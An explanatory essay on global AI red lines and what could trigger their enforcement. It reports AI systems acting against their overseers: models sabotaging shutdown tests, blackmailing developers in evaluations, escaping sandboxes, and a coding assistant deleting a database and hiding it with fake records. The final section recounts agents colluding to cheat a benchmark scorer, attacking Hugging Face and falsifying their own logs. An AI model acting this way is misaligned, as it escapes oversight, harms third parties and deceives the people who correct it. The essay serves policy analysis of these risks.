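# Global red lines for AI, and what could trigger their enforcement

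## What AI red lines are and who has called for them

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that governments agree in advance no developer or state may cross. The idea comes from arms control and the laws of war. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on estimating AI risks, places it in the tradition of the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Those treaties treat certain risks as intolerable, so states must prohibit them rather than just manage them. Scientists, companies, campaigners and UN officials have proposed similar limits for AI, mostly since 2024. As of December 2026, no global treaty contains an AI red line.

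Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Many frontier models now work as AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions over many steps with little human direction. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Superintelligence, which nobody has yet built, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

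### Limits on use, on behaviour and on building

People use the phrase "red line" to mean three different things. The first is a limit on use, which restricts what people and governments do with AI. As an example, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in 2025, say that no state may let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese heads of state accepted this principle in 2024.

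A limit on behaviour restricts what an AI system does, whatever its user wants. Under one such limit, developers would have to design their systems to refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, even from users who try to trick them. This example comes from *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the AI policy website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

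A limit on building restricts which systems anyone may create. The Global Call's organisers suggest a ban on developing any system that humans could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. Others would go further and forbid superintelligence, as in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

The same subject, such as impersonation, can fall under more than one heading. A limit on use forbids people from directing an AI system to impersonate someone. A limit on behaviour requires developers to build systems that never claim to be human, even when instructed to. The difference matters for enforcement because it changes who has to comply and when. Authorities can usually act on a forbidden use only after someone has attempted it, but they can test for a forbidden behaviour before release. To stop a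 forbidden system from being built, they have to know about the training run before it ends.

The Global Call's organisers sort their examples only into uses and behaviours, and put the ban on unstoppable systems under behaviours, which blurs this last distinction. Schwab and colleagues mapped existing rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Prohibitions there address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Waiting may be tolerable for fraud, but it is poorly suited to irreversible harms.

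### What an enforceable line needs

Some red lines are unconditional bans. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring, with no exception for social scoring done safely. A conditional commitment instead states what an organization will do if it observes a particular event. Under OpenAI's internal safety framework, for example, if a model reaches a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

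Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between red lines as prohibitions and red lines as tripwires. The Global Call's organisers define them as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats a red line more like a tripwire, a point at which developers or governments mount a large response. The researchers in that study disagreed about whether such tripwires work. One, formerly at a frontier company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An enforceable regime probably needs both forms, since without an agreed response, everyone would have to improvise when somebody broke a ban.

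A threshold is a value on a scale. A trigger is the observable event or measurement that requires or permits a stated response, and it occurs when something reaches the threshold.

A nuclear reactor has all of these parts. The line is a limit set in its licence, for example on the pressure of the cooling water, above which the pipes and vessel might fail. Instruments read the pressure continuously to detect trouble. The threshold is a somewhat lower pressure at which engineers set the protection system to act, and a reading that reaches it is the trigger. The protection system then automatically declares an emergency, and within seconds the agreed response follows, in which control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction. Enforcement comes from a regulator, which can keep the plant shut, fine its operator or withdraw the licence.

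An AI red line needs the same five things: the line itself, a way to detect a crossing, someone to declare it, an agreed response, and enforcement against any party that refuses to comply. The reactor also has two advantages that AI lacks: everyone measures pressure the same way, and engineers know roughly how much room to leave between the threshold and the disaster.

The OECD explainer would put the same burden of proof on AI developers that regulators put on nuclear operators, who must show before starting a reactor that the chance of failure is extraordinarily low, even if they do not yet know how to build a plant that safe. It also concedes that the developers of many current systems "probably" could not meet this standard, because nobody can trace in enough detail why a large language model produces what it does. Taken literally, a strict behavioural red line would therefore keep many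 of today's models off the market. How burdensome such a line would be, and who would resist it, depends largely on how much proof regulators would accept.

### Beijing and Seoul, 2024

Parts of the idea predate the current debate. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which hundreds of experts endorsed after their release in 2018, included a duty to terminate any AI system that humans can no longer control. The first prominent list of red lines for advanced AI came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

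In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the scientists proposed five lines and described the list as non-exhaustive:

- An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. The line also covers a system that creates new systems as capable as itself, or more so.
- An AI system must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
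- An AI system must not substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- An AI system must not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- An AI system must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

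Unlike the other red lines, the one on deception protects testers' ability to detect violations. A system that could reliably fool its testers could cross any of the other lines without their noticing.

Some of the five red lines are easier to test than others. According to the OECD explainer, self-replication involves identifiable actions, but power seeking is much harder to define. An agent that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task has, in a sense, increased its power. The explainer tentatively defines power seeking as an action that leaves the system with substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, which would seem to cover a lot of ordinary useful work. It suggests identifying what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area in between. "Substantially" is not quantified, and the weapons red line has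 a similar gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* criticises phrases like "meaningful uplift" (a real increase in someone's ability to make a weapon) for lacking the numbers that consistent enforcement requires.

To enforce the red lines, the Beijing scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and developers to show that their systems would not cross a line. Countries whose rules fell short of a global standard, as judged by an international audit, would lose access to world markets. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* again calls for developers to show domestic authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines. The Beijing text does not settle who would declare that a model had crossed a line. The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials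 on the second day of the meeting. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, the officials expressed enthusiasm, but they made no reported commitment.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai among them. According to the UK government, each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and what it would do to stay below that point. If it could not keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Later signatories brought the total to 20.

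These are conditional commitments, and the companies control almost every part of the mechanism. Each company writes its own thresholds (with advice from its home government "as appropriate"), runs or arranges the tests, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and carries out the response. The fifth part, enforcement, is missing because the commitments are voluntary. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a parallel statement that might have changed this. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for systems able to evade human oversight, and hoped to have proposals ready to discuss before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Shared thresholds have not replaced the companies' own. In September 2026, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, which is about AI that improves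 itself, still complained that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Three non-profit groups organised it: The Future Society, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By mid-2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed. Signatories include Geoffrey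 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, as well as senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation. No state has signed, as would be expected, since the call is in effect a petition to states.

The request is for governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and ensure that these are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested a more modest timetable. Willing states would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva would define a fuller set in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. On that schedule, the year would have ended with talks about a treaty, and operational enforcement would have come later.

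The Call did not include a definitive list of red lines. Its organisers give examples, such as autonomous weapons and self-replicating AI, but say that the campaign endorses none in particular and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it also postponed the work of definition, which had already caused problems for the Beijing list.

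Some of that work began in six workshops that the campaign held in five countries over the following months. The organisers report that the same six domains came up at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They take this as a sign of convergence and describe the domains as having surfaced independently. One campaign convened all six meetings, so "independently" is a little generous. The record of one meeting, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), also has a different list of seven domains. It merges manipulation with children's safety, and adds one domain on AI control of critical infrastructure and another on human rights and justice. The report cautions that its specific red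 lines did not have the full consensus of participants. So there is decent evidence that experts worry about the same areas, but much less that they would draw the same line within any of them.

When the Call was launched, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted "an uphill battle turning words into action". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the Call asked for, and there is no realistic prospect of one by 31 December. The demand has gained official backers, however. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI must remain under human control. Two of the Call's organisers welcomed the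 statement and also urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds, which suggests that even the modest version of the timetable had slipped.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking member states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted them to develop it within a year, which would mean by November 2027. The elements he listed were shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards, transparency, independent oversight and help for countries that lack the means, but they did not include a prohibition.

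## Why a line would have to be international, and who objects

In *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September, the UN's human rights chief called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI (Türk, 2026). He said that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should agree on red lines, with independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. This was a firmer request than the one Guterres made eleven weeks later, for talks on a framework.

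His first reason was that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, a concern he shared with industry insiders. He considered an AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Stanciuc points out that both examples have precedents. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Models from more than one developer have resorted to blackmail in published evaluations. His other reason was political. He said that a "handful of men" hold almost unlimited power over AI, and that delay benefits only the big technology companies, their owners and their enablers.

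Türk cannot bind any state, and Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) notes that he won his second term despite opposition from Moscow and Washington. But he addressed his call to a sensible group, because a limit on building dangerous systems needs the consent of everyone able to build them, and they are far fewer than the UN's members.

The case for an international line has four premises: that harm from advanced AI crosses borders, that whoever holds back alone falls behind rivals, that national law does not cover the danger, and that governments can agree on a few prohibitions more easily than on a full set of rules. Some of these premises are much better supported than others.

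### Harm that crosses borders

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats that need international cooperation. The OECD explainer adds that misuse could set off a financial crisis or a pandemic, and that a patchwork of national rules would do little against either.

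Schwab and colleagues describe how a developer largely determines a model's abilities during training, and how every product built on the model inherits them. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. If it can, people can generate those images wherever the model is available. Most of the governments affected can neither license nor tax the developer.

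This premise applies to only part of AI policy. If a biased hiring tool harms applicants in one country, that country can ban it on its own. Even the July breakout involved two American companies, so American law could in principle have dealt with it, although a target abroad would presumably have been no harder to reach. The premise is strongest for engineered pathogens, attacks that spread across networks, and AI systems that nobody can stop.

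### The race, in numbers

Competition gives developers and governments a reason to put speed ahead of safety, even if they would all rather go slower. A simple game-theory model shows why.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build a dangerous system. If only one builds, it gains a lead worth 4 and the other loses 6. Each system also creates a risk of catastrophe, with an expected loss of 3 for each side. If both build, neither gains a lead and each faces the risk from two systems. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

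| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −9, B: 1 |
| A builds | A: 1, B: −9 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −6 by building and −9 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up at −6 each although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

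In September, David Sacks, a White House adviser, asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. They don't, but a company that slows down alone moves from −6 to −9 in the table. The companies want the government to make a rule that also slows their rivals. A national law could do that among American companies but could not bind a Chinese one, so the race justifies an international limit only to the extent that the rivalry is international.

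Much depends on how dangerous the two sides think the system is. Call the expected cost of each system *d*. Building alone yields 4 − *d*, and building against a rival who also builds yields −2*d*, compared with −6 − *d* for holding back. That leaves three cases:

- If *d* is below 4, both sides build, as in the table.
- If *d* is between 4 and 6, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but builds if it expects the other to build.
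- If *d* is above 6, each side holds back even without an agreement.

Persuading both governments that the danger is larger than they thought would therefore achieve some of what a treaty would. In the middle case, reliable information about what the other side is doing might be enough.

With *d* back at 3, a bare promise to hold back changes nothing, because each side still gains by breaking it. If anyone caught building faces a penalty worth 8, and inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected penalty is 4. Building then yields −3 if the other side holds back, which is worse than the 0 from holding back too. If the other side builds, building yields −10, which is worse than the −9 from holding back. Each side therefore does better by holding back, whatever it expects the other to do.

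If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the expected penalty falls to 2. Building alone still brings a loss, at −1, but a side that suspects the other of cheating does better by cheating too (−8) than by complying (−9), so the agreement lasts only while each side trusts the other. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the expected penalty is 0.8, so building alone is again worthwhile and the race resumes.

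In reality, there are more than two rivals, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Repetition usually helps cooperation because rivals can punish cheating later, but it helps less if the first to cheat successfully gains a lead that nobody can reverse.

### What national law covers

An international line would be less necessary if countries' own laws already prohibited the most dangerous cases. Schwab and colleagues checked this for twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere. They found 101 relevant instruments, including laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills. For each provision, they recorded what it requires, of whom, and with what legal force. If a completed search turned up nothing, they recorded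 that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

The researchers counted 127 prohibitions across twenty jurisdictions. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability (something a system can do, whoever is using it) and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on use are binding, and about half name a way to detect a breach. Only about a fifth of the prohibitions on capability (roughly five) are binding, and two fifths name a way to detect a breach. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

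Detection is weak throughout. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. More than half of the remainder rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14% of the remainder, about eight prohibitions, name anyone else. The problem is worse among absolute bans, the closest thing in national law to a red line, where 27 of 39 name no means of detection. Most of them are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or reputational damage.

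The most severe dangers get the least attention. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability. They found more on loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates, and the wording varies widely between jurisdictions. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans, while New South Wales specifies a real-time kill switch and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a process for determining when a developer must not proceed.

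The study left out defence and national security rules, where governments may have put some restrictions on weapons, and it records what the texts require, which may differ from what officials do. It also left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. So it is good evidence that most governments have not covered the danger, but it cannot show that the United States and China would be unable to cover it with domestic law. They probably could, at least for their own developers, but the race gives each of them a reason not to go first.

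One large market might be able to set the rules for everyone. The EU's data protection law had something like this effect, because companies that had rebuilt their systems for Europe had little reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite opposing views on whether AI law will work the same way. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the fuller paperwork only to its European customers. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and separate versions for each market would cost too much. Even if the second view is right, I expect the effect to be weaker during testing before release, when the July breakout happened, because a market has most leverage over products on sale there.

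Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments can close many gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. They also discuss analyst Anton Leicht's argument that no international instrument can bind a US government that considers sovereignty over domestic AI strategically essential, and that other countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI. If he is right, a treaty will not fill the gap in national law.

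### A few prohibitions or a full rulebook

At the Security Council, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A comprehensive treaty would be harder, probably because countries would have to agree on many definitions, and the EU and South Korea already differ on which models count as high-risk. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. South Korea sets its figure at 10^26 and adds two conditions, on how advanced the model is and how severe its risks are. A model whose training falls between those figures is therefore in the EU's highest-risk class but outside Korea's.

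But a short prohibition is not necessarily easy to agree on. Amodei's example is easy largely because states have already outlawed biological weapons, and few would openly defend using AI to make them. They would give up little legitimate advantage by complying. A ban on building superintelligence would also fit in one sentence, but it would require states to give up what they are racing to build. So the premise holds well for limits on widely condemned uses and much less well for limits on building AI.

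### The objections

Some critics consider loss of control too speculative to legislate on. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a related point at the Security Council. According to Xinhua, he warned that science-fiction imagery and human-like descriptions of AI could increase public fear, and argued that such narratives should not drive decisions. But his speech only partly supports these critics, because he also asked for stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing AI incidents. Two months earlier, an autonomous AI agent had been involved in an attack on his company.

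Bengio answers such doubts by saying that the companies themselves admit the risks could be catastrophic (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also pointed to systems that have acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. A sceptic can accept this and still think a catastrophe unlikely, since the admissions show only what companies believe and the incidents so far have stopped well short of disaster.

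Even a low probability of losing control could justify a red line if the loss would be large enough. The expected loss of 3 in the table could come from a 30% chance of losing 10 or a 0.3% chance of losing 1,000. People who doubt the danger also have less reason to oppose a conditional commitment than an outright ban, because a well-designed trigger should never be met if loss of control never comes close. The main burdens would then be monitoring and the occasional false alarm.

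Delangue's larger worry was that a few companies and countries will control AI. In Xinhua's account, he said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers could be better equipped than defenders, and most firms and states could fall far behind the leading ones. He argued partly from his own experience. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that open-source AI helped his team fight off the July attack, and Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reports his account of how closed models had failed to defend the company.

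The market is already concentrated, with three providers accounting for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through developers' online interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection and argues for open models. Large closed developers also have views on what is dangerous. *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Amodei's own position is narrower than the headline, but a red line based on the headline's broader view would remove some of Anthropic's competitors.

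How far a limit would entrench the leaders depends on what form it takes. A limit on dangerous capabilities applies first to whoever reaches them first, which for now usually means the richest companies, and a small developer well below the limit might have to do very little. Heavy testing and paperwork for everyone would favour large companies. I think the objection is strongest against a freeze on building more capable systems, which would preserve the existing ranking of companies and countries. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded copies, so authorities would have to apply any limit before release. Delangue's remedy was greater openness, including mandatory sharing of full agent traces (the records of what an agent did), which is compatible with a red line. Türk treats the concentration of power as a reason to impose limits from outside.

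Some critics also suspect that AI companies support regulation out of self-interest. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2 December 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Amodei's proposals included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. He also wanted a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that the companies want to protect their market position and block new competitors.

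The charge fits some of these proposals better than others. Audits and resident evaluators are largely fixed costs, which a rich company can absorb more easily than a newcomer. The pause and the power to block training would mainly hold back frontier companies. Self-interest also does not explain why Bengio and Türk want limits, since neither runs an AI company. And if the companies were trying to capture Washington, they had had little success by September, when PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as "slamming into political intransigence".

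The last objection is that early limits would forfeit benefits in medicine and science. As an example, Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic had announced the discovery of a molecular machine that might provide a new way to edit genes, with uses in gene therapy. The table leaves out such benefits. If each system brings both sides benefits worth 2, the payoff when both build is −2 instead of −6, and a mutual limit is still better. If the benefits are worth 4, the payoff is +2, and the limit leaves everyone worse off. The break-even point is 3, where each system's benefits equal its expected harm.

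The OECD explainer replies that binding limits could create the public trust that AI needs, and could prevent disasters that would block progress for generations. That is plausible, but how much medicine would lose depends on what is banned. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons should do medicine little harm, although regulators would have to avoid obstructing work on vaccines. A ban on superintelligence could do far more harm, and some treatments would arrive too late for some patients even if the ban were temporary. Its advocates need to show both that the danger is real and that it outweighs those losses.

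## Loss of control as a trigger

Governments that doubt AI will ever escape human control could still agree now on what they would do if it did. They would need a definition of loss of control that different officials would apply to the same incident in the same way. The closest to an official definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the panel's first thematic brief, includes the panel's wording that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system.

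The definition joins the three tasks with "or", so failure at any one of them is enough. A system that ignores instructions therefore qualifies even if its operator can switch it off at any time. Because the definition also includes the word "reliably", people can be in control on most days and still fail the test, but it doesn't specify how many failures are too many.

Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. An agent that aims to cheat can do little damage if it lacks the skill to break into other systems or if it runs on a properly sealed computer. The conditions help explain an incident afterwards, but they do not define the point at which control is lost.

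Other definitions set different thresholds. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, reserves the term for a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The report also describes a US Senate bill from September 2025 with a much lower threshold, under which a system that behaves contrary to human instruction is already in a "loss-of-control scenario". Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, notes that the term also appears in California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, and that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what it means.

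### Four meanings of "uncontrollable"

A treaty that banned "uncontrollable" AI could refer to any of four situations, which differ in what an inspector could see and when.

| Meaning | What would show it | Visible before serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A containment failure that people stop | Network traffic, activity logs, a complaint from whoever the system reached | Often, but only once the system is out |
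| A system that resists being stopped | Shutdown tests | Yes, if it behaves in tests as it would outside them |
| A system that nobody can stop any more | Failed attempts to stop it | No |
| A kind of system that no known method could control | Evidence about the methods of control | Yes, but as a judgement about the future |

A containment failure is an episode in which an AI system acts outside the environment meant to hold it. It is the easiest of the four to establish, because it leaves computer records. The term also covers minor events that few governments would want to treat as international emergencies. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an internal OpenAI model once spent about an hour getting out of its sandbox to post its results publicly, although it had been told to post them only on the company's messaging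 system.

Researchers can test whether a system resists shutdown before it is released. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which Palisade Research, a non-profit group, tried to shut down AI models halfway through a task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority over the task, sabotage became less common, but some models still did it. Ambiguous instructions may therefore explain some of the original resistance, but evidently not all of it. Inspectors learn less from a passed shutdown test than from a failed one, because OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they showed awareness of being evaluated.

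Most people take "loss of control" to mean that nobody can stop a system, which is the worst trigger of the four. People can prove this only by trying everything and failing, and by then a treaty's agreed response would presumably fail too.

That leaves systems that no known method could control. The Global Call's suggested ban on systems that humans could not shut down immediately has to rely partly on this trigger, since regulators would need to judge a system before anyone ran it. They could act early enough, but they would have nothing to measure. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the UN panel's earlier preliminary report found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. Today's models would meet the trigger if the lack of a guarantee were enough, but probably no model ever would if regulators had to prove that control was impossible. A treaty would have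 to set a standard of proof between these two and say who bears the burden of meeting it.

### The IST warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues avoid having to choose a single definition by using a scale. They borrow it from a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts first list indicators, which are the things to watch for, such as a build-up of military equipment. An indication is evidence that one of them is actually happening. For loss of control, the report lists seven indicators:

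- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing to comply
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, sometimes together with other AI systems
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs in people, whether by misstatement or by omission
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or other outside resources beyond what the operator allowed
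- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal because training never exposed the difference
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safety properties over repeated use

In one experiment on goal misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept running right. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which in training had always looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

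Some indicators also involve more guesswork than others. Scheming is much harder to prove to a sceptical government than unauthorised access, which shows up in network records, because somebody has to work out what the system was pursuing while it appeared to comply.

The report's summary refers to five warning levels, but there are six, numbered 0 to 5, counting the baseline.

| Level | Main criteria |
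|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production (real use), or several research findings pointing to the same indicator; behaviour in deployment remains sporadic |
| 3, high | Production incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
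| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system that has succeeded in pursuing misaligned aims on its own, with cascading effects |

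Level 2 is easy to reach because the "or" in its definition makes one isolated production incident enough. The report describes such an incident from 2025, in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion, and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. By the scheme's test, the world was therefore at Level 2 or higher when IST published the report in February 2026, although the report does not state the current level. A trigger set at Level 2 would have fired immediately and could not have fired again in July.

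The scheme also attaches no particular response to any level. It is meant to help companies and governments agree on responses in advance, and its thresholds will not serve as triggers until they make those commitments. Its designers warn that by Level 4, the systems concerned may already be widely used and may act too fast for people to contain them.

### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that campaigns on AI risk, roughly a third of the tasks had accidentally been made impossible.

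The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to communicate. From 8 to 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, most of them about how to cheat on the benchmark. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

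The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answer for any task, including the impossible ones. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without fooling the scorer.

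The agents organised themselves to carry out the attack. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

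IST, citing Hugging Face's forensic timeline, counts about 17,600 autonomous actions over four and a half days. The large-scale phase was shorter. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, and most of the agents stopped early the next day. According to 80,000 Hours, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. The lasting damage seems to have been slight. Hugging Face wrote on its blog that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and a limited set of internal datasets. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* says that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity benchmarks, and that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models.

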